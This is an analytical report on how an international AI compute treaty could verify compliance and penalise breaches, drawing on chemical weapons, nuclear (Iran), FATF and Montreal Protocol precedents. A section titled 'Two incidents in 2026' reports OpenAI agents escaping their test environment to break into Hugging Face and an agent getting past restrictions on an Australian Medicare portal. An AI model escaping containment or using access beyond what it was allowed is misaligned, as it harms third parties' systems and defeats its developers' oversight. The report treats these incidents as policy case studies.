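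1. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, and the state has ten days to answer.
2. If the asking party finds the answer inadequate, it can have the Council ask again. The Council may call on the Director-General, who heads the treaty organisation's staff, to form a group of experts. They examine all the available information and write a factual report.
3. If that doesn't help, the asking party can request a special session of the Council, which both states may attend even if they have no seat on it.
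4. After 60 days without a resolution, or sooner if the matter is urgent, it can request a special session of all the parties.

A party can also skip these steps and demand a challenge inspection of any site on another party's territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

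The inspected state may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. The inspectors' report covers what they found and how well the state cooperated. All parties receive the report and can comment on it. The Council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost.

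### Article XI of the US–China draft

Scher and colleagues reduce the procedure to three paragraphs:

1. Any party can raise a concern about another party's possible breach, about an ambiguous situation, or about misuse of the force that Article XII allows. It notifies the other party and tells the Director-General and the Executive Council. The other party acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
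2. If this doesn't settle the matter, the first party can ask the Council to help clarify and adjudicate it, and can request a challenge inspection. The Council supplies any relevant information it has. It may also have the technical body compile more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
3. If the Council determines that there was a violation, it can require more monitoring or restrictions on AI activities, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII, which include military force.

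Scher and colleagues cut the Convention's ten-day reply period to five because digital developments spread so quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. They hope rulings will come fast enough for governments to wait for them before using force. But Article XI sets no deadline for anything after the fifth day, so a slow Council could easily use up the time saved by the shorter reply period.

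Five days is also long enough for a prohibited training run, so a state could answer on time and still let its developer finish the model. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 2.9 days. They would perform 1.7 × 10^24 operations in five days and 3.5 × 10^24 in ten.

One remedy, which isn't in the draft, is to pause the suspected run until the state has replied. A five-day pause would waste $2.4 million of computing time at $2 per chip-hour, so the treaty would have to compensate innocent developers and limit how often rivals could ask for a pause.

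The two procedures differ most on who can block an inspection. Scher and colleagues require consensus in the Executive Council, so the US or China could veto an inspection of its own data centres. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same Article XI but a Council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. This Council approves inspections by majority, so no state has a veto, but the article does not stop an accused member from voting on its own case.

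| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | 10 days | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify |
| Blocking an inspection | Three-quarters of the Council, without the two states concerned | Any member of the Council |
| Access to the site | Up to 108 hours after the team enters the country | Within 24 hours of the Council's call |
| Choice of inspectors | Director-General | Both states must approve them |
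| Limit on inspections | None, but abuse may cost the accuser money | 20 a year in each party's territory |

The faster access in the AI draft makes sense because a company can delete logs in minutes. The Convention has the better rule on blocking inspections, which is that they proceed unless a large majority objects, though this rule is still untested. An AI treaty could combine it with the draft's 24-hour limit, but the US and China would probably resist giving up their veto.

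### Who supplies the evidence

Inspectors usually need outside help to find undeclared sites, and Article X of the draft relies on national intelligence for much of that help. Each party can use satellites and other remote sensing, and promises not to interfere with other parties' monitoring or hide anything from it. Scher and colleagues point out that governments have helped nuclear inspectors this way before, by sharing satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment.

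Governments that supply intelligence often won't say how they got it, and the intelligence is sometimes wrong. The US gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, and in March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that they were not authentic. An AI treaty body should therefore ask for information it can check itself, such as the address of a building or the serial numbers of chips.

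Whistleblowers may be the only source of information about work inside a military site. Article X protects employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations in good faith, along with their families. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting, requires parties to offer them asylum, and treats retaliation as a separate violation.

However, the same article requires the technical body to give the US and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. An engineer who reported a secret Chinese project would have to expect the report to reach Beijing. The article does tell the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but even an anonymous report can reveal its author if only a few people knew about the project. Drafters would need to exempt these reports from the sharing rule.

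Companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, but the draft gives them no separate role as sources. In October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for incidents in which its agents had misbehaved, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The search covered about 50 petabytes of data and used around 7,000 processors. An inspectorate could hardly repeat that work, but it could re-examine a random sample of the records to check whether the company had missed or left anything out.

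### How sure the members should be

Scher and colleagues' draft requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" for Protective Actions, which can include bombing a data centre. But Article XI doesn't state how sure the Council must be before it finds a violation or issues a reprimand. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention has no explicit standard either. The International Court of Justice has asked for "fully conclusive" evidence of exceptionally grave charges such as genocide, while chemical weapons investigators in Syria looked for "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone was responsible.

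Because such phrases leave a lot of room, it helps to work through an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state is hiding a breach. A monitoring method raises an alarm in 90% of cases where there is a breach and in 5% of cases where there isn't. In 2,000 such cases, 100 states would be hiding something and 1,900 would be innocent. The method would raise 90 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is correct is

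P(breach | one alarm) = (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

If a second method is equally accurate and fully independent of the first, both raise an alarm for 81 of the 100 guilty states and for about 5 of the 1,900 innocent ones:

P(breach | two alarms) = (0.05 × 0.90²) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90² + 0.95 × 0.05²) ≈ 94%

Whether 49% or 94% is enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability of a breach, C(wrongful) the cost of suspending an innocent state and C(missed) the cost of failing to suspend a guilty one. Suspending the state has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(wrongful), and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C(missed). Suspension is the better choice when the second cost is larger, which means when

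p > C(wrongful) ÷ (C(wrongful) + C(missed))

If a wrongful suspension is four times as harmful as a missed one, suspension is justified only when the probability of a violation is above 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. Two independent alarms raise the probability above that threshold, but a single alarm leaves it well below.

C(missed) should include only the harm that suspension would have prevented, even if a single prohibited training run could kill everyone. Taking away a state's vote doesn't shut down its chips, so the danger of a breach doesn't automatically justify reversing the ratio, which would lower the threshold to 20% and make one alarm sufficient for suspension. The danger may justify a fast inspection on weak evidence. If an unnecessary inspection does a tenth as much harm as a missed one, the same formula gives a threshold of about 9%.

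In this example, the members should inspect after the first alarm. Suppose the inspectors find 95% of real breaches and wrongly report a breach at 1% of innocent sites. The table shows how the probability changes.

| Evidence | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One alarm | 49% |
| One alarm, then a clean inspection | 5% |
| One alarm, then an inspection that reports a breach | 99% |
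| Two independent alarms | 94% |

A clean inspection almost exactly cancels the alarm, so a state that has nothing to hide has good reason to let the inspectors in.

#### Why signals are rarely independent

Suppose the first alarm comes from a building's electricity use and the second from its heat in infrared satellite images. A weather-forecasting centre full of powerful computers would set off both. If the second method repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the probability that the member has broken the rules is only 63% after two alarms. To reach 80% in this example, the second method must repeat no more than about 21% of the first one's false alarms.

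Human sources can overlap in the same way. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, gave German intelligence false information about mobile weapons laboratories, which then appeared in several American assessments. Analysts who have seen one alarm also tend to look harder for a second. Different detection methods are likely to miss the same breaches too, since a government that disguises a data centre's power use will probably try to hide its heat as well.

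The 90% and 5% in the example are assumptions, because the real rates are uncertain. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power monitoring falsely detects AI training, and reports that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when a developer spreads the work over several cloud companies. Investigators should ask what innocent explanation could account for all the signals, and then look for evidence that it can't account for. For example, sales records showing that the building's owner had bought 8,000 AI chips would add much more than a third measurement of the building's heat.

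### Separating fact-finders from voters

Two honest governments can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In the example, the alarm is 18 times as likely if the state is guilty than if it is innocent. Even if both governments use the 80% threshold, an ally that starts with a 5% suspicion reaches 49% after one alarm and votes against suspension, while a rival that starts at 20% reaches 82% and votes for it. Experts can estimate how much more likely guilt makes the alarm, but they have no special knowledge of how far to trust a government beforehand or how bad a wrongful suspension would be.

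That is a good reason to have experts report on the evidence and governments vote on what to do. Separating these roles also makes it harder for a government to steer an investigation toward the result it wants.

The separation can go too far, as it did with chemical weapons in Syria. The International Peace Institute (2017) explains that the organisation's Fact-Finding Mission there had no mandate to identify who was responsible for an attack. A joint body with the UN had that mandate, but Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018 the Convention's parties voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators. An AI treaty could avoid this gap by authorising its experts from the start to name the developer and the state involved.

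### The findings on Iran

The IAEA's dealings with Iran show how much can depend on the vote even when the technical work is thorough. Its inspectors found uranium particles at places that Iran never declared. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), dated 31 May, the Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, which had belonged to a structured programme that ran until the early 2000s. He could not determine whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept outside the Agency's view.

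The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a resolution which its 35-member Board of Governors adopted on 12 June, found that Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly amounted to non-compliance. The Board had only to show that Iran owed the inspectors an explanation and hadn't given a credible one, so it established non-compliance without finding that Iran was building a weapon. An AI treaty could similarly oblige states to account for every large cluster of chips. Inspectors could then establish a breach without proving what a hidden cluster had been used to train.

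AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported that the resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it. DW reported that Iran called the resolution political and announced a new enrichment site. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the US soon joined.

The IAEA's Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council until September 2026, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. By then, UN sanctions had already returned under a separate procedure. Twenty years earlier, the Board had also found Iran in breach first and reported it later.

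| Vote | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| June 2026 | Demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China abstained in 2005, supported the report in 2006 and voted against all three later resolutions. Their relations with the West had changed a great deal in between, which probably explains their votes better than any difference in the quality of the inspectors' work. The Board took under five months to go from a finding to a report the first time and fifteen months the second. Even then, Arab News thought the Security Council was unlikely to take concrete action, since Russia and China can veto it.

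Iran's mission in Vienna argues that the IAEA's Board exceeded its powers and has an aggressor among its members, according to Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*. Bias among the accusers wouldn't have changed the result in June 2025, because the resolution would still have passed by 15 votes to 3 without the four countries that proposed it (the US, Britain, France and Germany).

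Iran has a better argument about what happened after the bombing. *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks* (Cakirtekin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 inspectors had gone nearly a year without the access they needed to verify Iran's enriched uranium. Iran's representative replied in September that it couldn't give them safe access while military operations continued, according to *UN Security Council to consider IAEA resolution accusing Iran* (Vestnik Kavkaza). This at least partly excuses the missing inspections, although Iran could still have sent written information. It doesn't explain the older uranium traces, which the Agency had asked about for years before the war.

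An AI treaty that allows force could easily make violations harder to establish. Under Article XII of the draft from Scher and colleagues, a party that believes it has credible evidence may attack a data centre as a last resort, without waiting for the Council to find a violation. The attack could destroy the evidence and give the accused state a reason to keep inspectors out.

### When a company's conduct is a breach by its state

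Under general international law, a state isn't responsible for everything its companies do, but it becomes responsible if it directs or controls the conduct, or later adopts it as its own. It can also break a separate duty to prevent the conduct. The International Court of Justice drew this distinction in its 1980 judgment on the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. The militants who stormed the embassy weren't acting for Iran at first, but Iran had failed in its duty to protect the building. The occupation became Iran's act once its leaders endorsed it.

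Since private companies build most advanced AI, the draft treaties make governments responsible for preventing violations. The version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" dangerous development on its territory and not to let any entity there exceed the training limits. Scher and colleagues also address work split between countries. If a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, each state must, under their Article VIII, stop the part of any prohibited research that takes place within its jurisdiction.

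A duty to "prevent" prohibited training runs could mean that any such run puts the state in breach, however good its regulator, or only that the state must make a serious effort to prevent them. The first reading punishes governments for crimes they couldn't have detected and gives them a reason to hide any they discover. The second lets a government excuse itself by not looking. A treaty could instead require the state to stop and report every prohibited run, but penalize it only if it had no adequate law, ignored a warning or concealed the run. No published draft makes this distinction.

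### Two incidents in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the restrictions on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Neither incident breached an AI treaty, because none bound the US in 2026. The table shows who had evidence of each incident and when. Its Hugging Face entries draw on OpenAI's August report, and its Medicare entries draw mainly on documents that the Australian government released in November.

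| Date (2026) | Event | Who had the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Models under test have reached the open internet | A team inside OpenAI |
| 19 June | An agent enters the Medicare portal | OpenAI's records, unread |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face, in their logs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI |
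| By 12 August | A review finds the Medicare incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | An inbox for security tips |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute are told | The Australian government |
| 24 September | Australia announces the breach | The public |

#### Hugging Face

Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company conceded some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". So there was already evidence of a containment failure in late May, but no other government or inspector could have seen it.

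The draft from Scher and colleagues would presumably have banned the models involved, since developers use far more than 10^24 FLOP to train a current frontier model. A treaty that allowed such models would need other duties, to contain them during tests and to report escapes. The US could argue that it didn't know about the escape in May, but the other members could answer that this was because it hadn't required its developers to report. It is also much easier to prove that a member lacks a law than that it made too little effort.

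Article XI would have worked poorly in the first few days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Another government wouldn't have known which state to ask, because nobody had yet publicly identified the agents. If it had asked the US on 21 July, the clarification would have been due on 26 July, but OpenAI didn't publish its full account until 26 August. Even ten days would have allowed only a preliminary answer, so the treaty could require a preliminary answer within five days and a complete report some weeks later. It would also need a way to ask all members at once whether they recognise an attack.

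#### The Medicare portal

Australia couldn't have started a clarification procedure either, because it hadn't noticed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would also investigate why its systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. For incidents like this, a treaty depends almost entirely on a duty to self-report.

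OpenAI sent that email 84 days after the agent first entered the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. OpenAI's own review had found the incident at least 29 days before the email. California's 15-day rule for serious incidents might not have covered this one, but a 15-day limit would have required notice by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent it.

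Kwon told the hearing that the company had first wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned to inform people even with partial information. Early information can be wrong. Australian officials first suspected that the agent had also misused three other government sites, then judged those visits to be normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, some of it non-public. A treaty should therefore let companies and states correct a first report without penalty, or they will wait to report until they are certain.

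The Australian government was slow as well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* shows that staff first saw the email 35 and a half hours after it arrived, which would have left them half an hour to meet the 36-hour limit in Article XI. They needed four more days to confirm the weakness in the portal, and another four passed before the AI Safety Institute heard about it. Each member would need a contact point staffed day and night. Assessors could test this before admission by sending a message at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

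Albanese took his complaint to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Under a treaty, he could also have sent a formal request to Washington. OpenAI had admitted the main facts, so the Council wouldn't have needed probabilities to establish what happened. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the US government directed the agent, so the intrusion itself wouldn't have counted as an American act. The Council would have had to decide whether the US should have made OpenAI report what it knew by 12 August, and whether a month's delay over a low-impact breach was serious enough to penalise.

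## Warnings, lists and suspension

Once members have established a breach, they need a response that harms the offender more than the treaty. Existing regimes offer many options, from technical help to expulsion, but the published AI drafts offer few options between extra monitoring and military force. The drafts in Scher and colleagues' paper and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let a council take away a violator's chips or call for sanctions, but not suspend its vote or its membership.

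### Suspending the treaty or suspending the member

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the other parties can suspend a treaty's operation towards a state that has committed a material breach. A treaty's own suspension clause can instead let them suspend some of that state's membership rights. The difference matters for AI because suspending the treaty releases the offending state from its duties.

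Under Article 60, a state commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention doesn't allow, or if it breaks a rule essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret training run above a compute cap would clearly qualify. Submitting a chip register a week late probably wouldn't, but leaving half of the state's data centres out of it might.

Under Article 72, the states concerned no longer have to perform the treaty towards each other while it is suspended, but they mustn't obstruct its resumption. If the members of a compute treaty suspended it towards a state that had exceeded the compute cap, that state could train any model it liked and turn inspectors away without breaking the treaty again.

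Another rule in Article 60 could be even more damaging. If one party's breach radically changes the position of every party, any other party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself. The usual example is a disarmament treaty, since a state that has given up its weapons is in danger once a neighbour rearms. A secret training run in one leading country would fit the rule well, and every other party could use it to justify a run of its own.

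Drafters can avoid both results, because a treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60. An AI treaty could list the rights that members may suspend, keep all duties in force, and exclude the general rule. Article 7 of the EU's founding treaty similarly allows the other governments to suspend a member's voting rights while its obligations remain binding.

No draft AI treaty has a clause setting out which rights a suspended state loses and which duties it keeps, so this division is only an illustration. A suspended state would lose its votes and committee seats, and could no longer rent computing time, buy chips or see detailed test results. It would still have to obey the cap, admit inspectors, report incidents and pay its contributions. It should probably still receive incident warnings, because an AI agent that spreads through its networks could then attack other states'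 networks.

Members of a treaty without its own clause would also have to follow a very slow procedure. Under Article 65, a party that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the others and wait three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the two sides look for a settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve more months, either side can request conciliation, but the conciliators' report isn't binding. If every step took its full time, the report would arrive after about two and a half years. On the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about seventeenfold by then.

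Even this conciliation procedure might not be available against the US and China, the countries that matter most. The US has never ratified the Vienna Convention, and China acceded with a reservation to Article 66, which contains the procedure. Waiting without objecting is also risky, because under Article 45 a government that learns of a breach and acts as though it had accepted the breach can lose the right to invoke it.

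### Assistance and cautions in the Montreal Protocol

In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on three responses to a country that misses its limits on ozone-damaging chemicals. They can offer assistance, issue a caution, or suspend specific rights, such as rights to trade and funding. A committee of ten parties examines the case and recommends a response, and then all the parties decide. A country that can't comply despite its best efforts can report itself.

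Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it told the other parties that it couldn't stop making CFCs by the deadline of 1 January 1996. It asked for more time, as did several of its neighbours. The parties asked for a detailed phase-out plan and supported international funding for it, but they also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, over Russia's objection. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, then paid to convert Russian factories, and ten governments contributed to closing the plants that made the chemicals. Production ended in December 2000, nearly five years late.

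Money was much of the reason Russia complied. Its economy had shrunk badly, its factories were already making far fewer of these chemicals, and the funders wanted regular reports before they paid. The export restriction added some pressure and was arguably a limited use of the third response. But the case mostly shows that assistance works on a government that is short of money and has little to gain from continuing production.

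If a state's testing institute loses half its staff to private companies, the other members of an AI treaty should lend it experts before they threaten it. Assistance makes much less sense for a government that is hiding a training run, since it already has the chips and engineers it needs. The treaty should therefore let members skip steps. A state that submits its register late might get help and then a caution, while one that conceals a data centre could be suspended immediately.

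### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on countries mainly by publishing their names. Its grey list, officially the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", follows a regular cycle:

1. Assessors evaluate a country's laws against money laundering and how well they work. A poor result can send the country to a review group.
2. The country normally has a year to fix the main problems before the FATF decides whether to list it. Under rules from 2024, the least developed countries can have two.
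3. If it doesn't fix enough, its government commits to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF adds the country to the list.
4. The FATF reviews progress and updates the list three times a year.
5. When the country has largely completed the plan, a team visits to check that the reforms are in place and that the government means to keep them.
6. If the visit goes well, the FATF removes the country at its next meeting.

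Pakistan was put on the FATF's grey list in June 2018 and left in October 2022, after completing 34 actions in two successive plans. The United Arab Emirates left after just under two years. The FATF can put countries that pose a serious risk and don't cooperate on its black list, and it then tells its members to take stronger measures against them. At the end of 2025, North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on the black list.

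An FATF member on the grey list keeps its vote. Turkey and South Africa remained full members throughout their time on the list. Banks and investors impose the penalty by asking customers from listed countries more questions, charging them more or avoiding them altogether.

#### How much a listing costs

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated this cost in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. The FATF tends to list countries with weak institutions, and investors might avoid those countries anyway, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of listing. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose control variables from a large set of candidates, then estimated the effect after controlling for them.

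They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the grey list. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. They estimated each category separately, so the three figures don't add up to the total.

That would be a very large effect for a list that imposes no sanctions, and the estimate may well be too high, because control variables only account for what somebody has measured. If a banking scandal frightens investors and also leads the FATF to act, the method may attribute the scandal's damage to the listing. Louis de Koker, John Howell and Nicholas Morris reviewed the research in 2023 and found it divided on the economic consequences. An average can also hide large differences between countries. The United Arab Emirates attracted about $23 billion of foreign direct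 investment in 2022 and $31 billion in 2023, both above the 2021 figure, although it was on the grey list for most of that time.

An AI treaty body could publish a similar list of states whose supervision of training runs is inadequate. Chip makers and cloud companies would then check customers from those states more carefully, and developers might build data centres elsewhere. This could work well on a country that hopes to attract data centres, such as Malaysia. It would have less effect on the US or China. Both have large markets of their own, and buyers would be reluctant to give up the leading models because of a listing.

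### Syria's loss of rights

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended Syria's rights on 21 April 2021, the first time it had done so to a member. A year earlier, its investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin and chlorine in March 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites involved, but Syria declared neither. Nine days before the suspension, a second report attributed a 2018 chlorine attack to the Syrian air force.

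The members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights. It could no longer vote, stand for election to the Council or hold any office in the organisation. Syria remained bound by the whole Convention, including the duties to destroy its weapons and admit inspectors.

The suspension required a two-thirds majority of members "present and voting", which leaves out abstentions. By that count, 85% voted in favour. If abstentions had counted as votes, the share would have been 64% and the motion would have failed. A treaty's definition of a majority can therefore matter as much as the threshold, because many governments prefer not to take sides.

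The suspension, which took four years to impose, doesn't seem to have changed Syria's conduct. Most of the OPCW's questions about its declaration were still open more than three years later. Serious cooperation began only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, which had nothing to do with voting rights at the OPCW. The suspension did have some modest results. It stopped Syria from voting on its own case, and the vote to impose it made it harder for Syria to claim that only its enemies accused it.

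### Russia's removals

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the FATF restricted its membership in stages. In June 2022 it barred Russia from leadership roles and from decisions on standards and membership. On 24 February 2023 it suspended Russia's membership, the first time it had suspended any country. Russia still has to follow the FATF's standards and pay its contributions, and it kept its place in a regional partner body for Eurasia.

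The FATF said that Russia's actions went against its core principles, but it didn't claim that Russia's rules on money laundering had become inadequate. Ukraine also asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, but the FATF had not done so by the end of 2025. Members of an AI treaty will face pressure to punish wars and human rights abuses by withdrawing a state's rights under the treaty. They should be careful about doing so, because a state has less reason to obey the cap if it can lose its rights even while obeying it.

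The Council of Europe moved much faster, suspending Russia the day after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Article 8 of the Council's Statute allows the Committee of Ministers to suspend a member's rights of representation and to end its membership. The Committee had never applied the article before, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (2022). Russia announced its withdrawal on 15 March, and the Committee ended its membership the next day.

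While Russia was only suspended, it was still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention ceased to apply to it in September 2022, six months after the expulsion. Russians, who had filed more cases at the European Court of Human Rights than people from any other country, could then no longer complain to it about new abuses. The Russian government may have been glad of this. Expelling a dangerous member from an AI treaty would be a similar mistake, because inspectors would lose their right of entry when they most needed it.

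### Whether suspension changes conduct

*The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, a January 2024 draft paper by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, provides the broadest evidence. They checked 534 international organisations, using news reports, the organisations' websites and archives, and found 104 suspensions between 1939 and 2022. More than half followed coups, rigged elections, human rights abuses or other retreats from democracy. Only 37% of organisations have a suspension clause in their charter, but some without one have still suspended members.

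Organisations do not suspend members consistently. Donno (2010), in *Who Is Punished?*, notes that regional organisations vary greatly in whether they respond to violations of democratic norms, even in democratic regions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *Replication Data for: Credible Commitments?*, attribute the pattern of suspensions to both geopolitics and each organisation's own rules. This suggests a clear suspension clause helps but doesn't remove politics from the decision.

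In their draft, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas looked only at suspensions for democratic backsliding. Organisations usually suspend a state soon after something terrible happens there, and often alongside other penalties, so the effect of the suspension is hard to isolate. They used two-stage models, which first estimate what leads to a suspension and then estimate its consequences, and controlled for the backsliding itself.

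After suspension, states had worse political risk scores and lower investor confidence, and other organisations were more likely to sanction them. The damage to reputation was greater for democracies and partly democratic states than for autocracies, and for weak economies than for strong ones. It came mainly from suspensions by organisations with many democratic members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) likewise concludes that leaving an organisation, by choice or by force, damages a state's reputation.

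But the draft found no effect of suspension on a country's level of democracy, the time until its next election or its risk of civil war. This isn't surprising, since a general who has just seized power would have to give it up to satisfy the organisation. A government that believed it was about to build a decisive military technology could have just as much to gain from breaking a compute cap. Suspension might work better on a government that had merely neglected its inspectorate, because it would have less to gain.

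The studies may also understate what a threat of suspension achieves, because a government that corrects its conduct after a threat doesn't appear among the suspended states. Some threatened governments leave instead. Greece's military junta withdrew from the Council of Europe in 1969 before the Committee of Ministers could vote, and the Maldives left the Commonwealth in 2016 after a warning. An AI treaty should therefore keep a suspended or accused state bound by its duties through the whole notice period for withdrawal.

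### Four voting rules

A penalty is only credible if the members can actually adopt it. Suspension clauses use four main kinds of rule.

| Rule | When the penalty takes effect | Who can stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | When nobody objects | Any member, sometimes excluding the accused | EU Article 7 |
| Two-thirds vote | When enough members vote for it | The accused and its friends, if they cast more than a third of the votes | Syria at the OPCW |
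| Automatic | When a measurable condition is met | Nobody, unless members ignore the rule or grant an exception | UN members in arrears |
| Effect unless members vote against it | At a deadline | Whoever can assemble a vote to stop it | UN sanctions on Iran |

When a decision requires consensus, one loyal ally can block it to protect an accused state, even if the accused state can't vote. Suspending an EU member's votes requires all the other governments to find that it has seriously and persistently breached EU values. The EU opened proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, but each government promised to protect the other, and neither lost its vote. The FATF has a looser version of consensus. According to press reports, Pakistan needed three objectors to stay off the grey list in February 2018, and it lost when China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections, leaving only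 Turkey.

Automatic rules work best on small states. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. Poor countries regularly lose their votes this way, and larger ones occasionally do, as Iran did in 2022. In 1964 the Soviet Union reached the limit because it refused to pay for peacekeeping missions it opposed. The Assembly avoided a confrontation by holding almost the whole session without formal votes, and in 1965 the US stopped insisting on the penalty.

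#### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The Security Council used the fourth kind of rule in Resolution 2231, which lifted sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. If a participant in the deal notified the Council of significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, although a veto usually blocks sanctions.

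Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members (Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria) voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months also received four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

Russia and China said that the return of UN sanctions on Iran had no legal effect and that they wouldn't enforce them. The snapback rule could reimpose the sanctions despite their opposition, but it couldn't make them apply the sanctions. The rule also depends heavily on who may trigger it. The US tried to do so in August 2020, two years after President Trump had left the Iran nuclear deal, and thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members rejected its claim to be a participant.

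### When the accused is the US or China

The voting rule matters most if one of the two leading AI powers breaks the treaty. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that would start with two members, the US and China. China would block any finding against it that needed its agreement, but if the accused state couldn't vote, the US would decide alone and the finding would carry no more weight than an American accusation. No voting rule can solve this with only two members, so other states would need seats, or independent experts would have to make the finding.

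The version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids the problem on paper because its 15-member Council decides most matters by majority. Eight votes could find the US in violation and require it to give up AI hardware. But the Council could hardly collect the hardware, and the US might refuse to join a treaty that allowed such a ruling.

A simple condition shows how much a likely veto weakens deterrence. Let d be the chance that members detect a breach, v the chance that they then vote to punish it, L what the state would lose and G what it gains from cheating. A government that weighs only these things will comply if

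d × v × L > G

Suppose members detect 80% of breaches. If a small state has a 90% chance of being punished once caught, the penalty must be about 1.4 times the gain to deter a breach. If a powerful state's allies and vetoes reduce that chance to 10%, the penalty must be 12.5 times the gain. Suspending a vote, or denying computing time to a country with plenty of its own chips, is a far smaller penalty than that.

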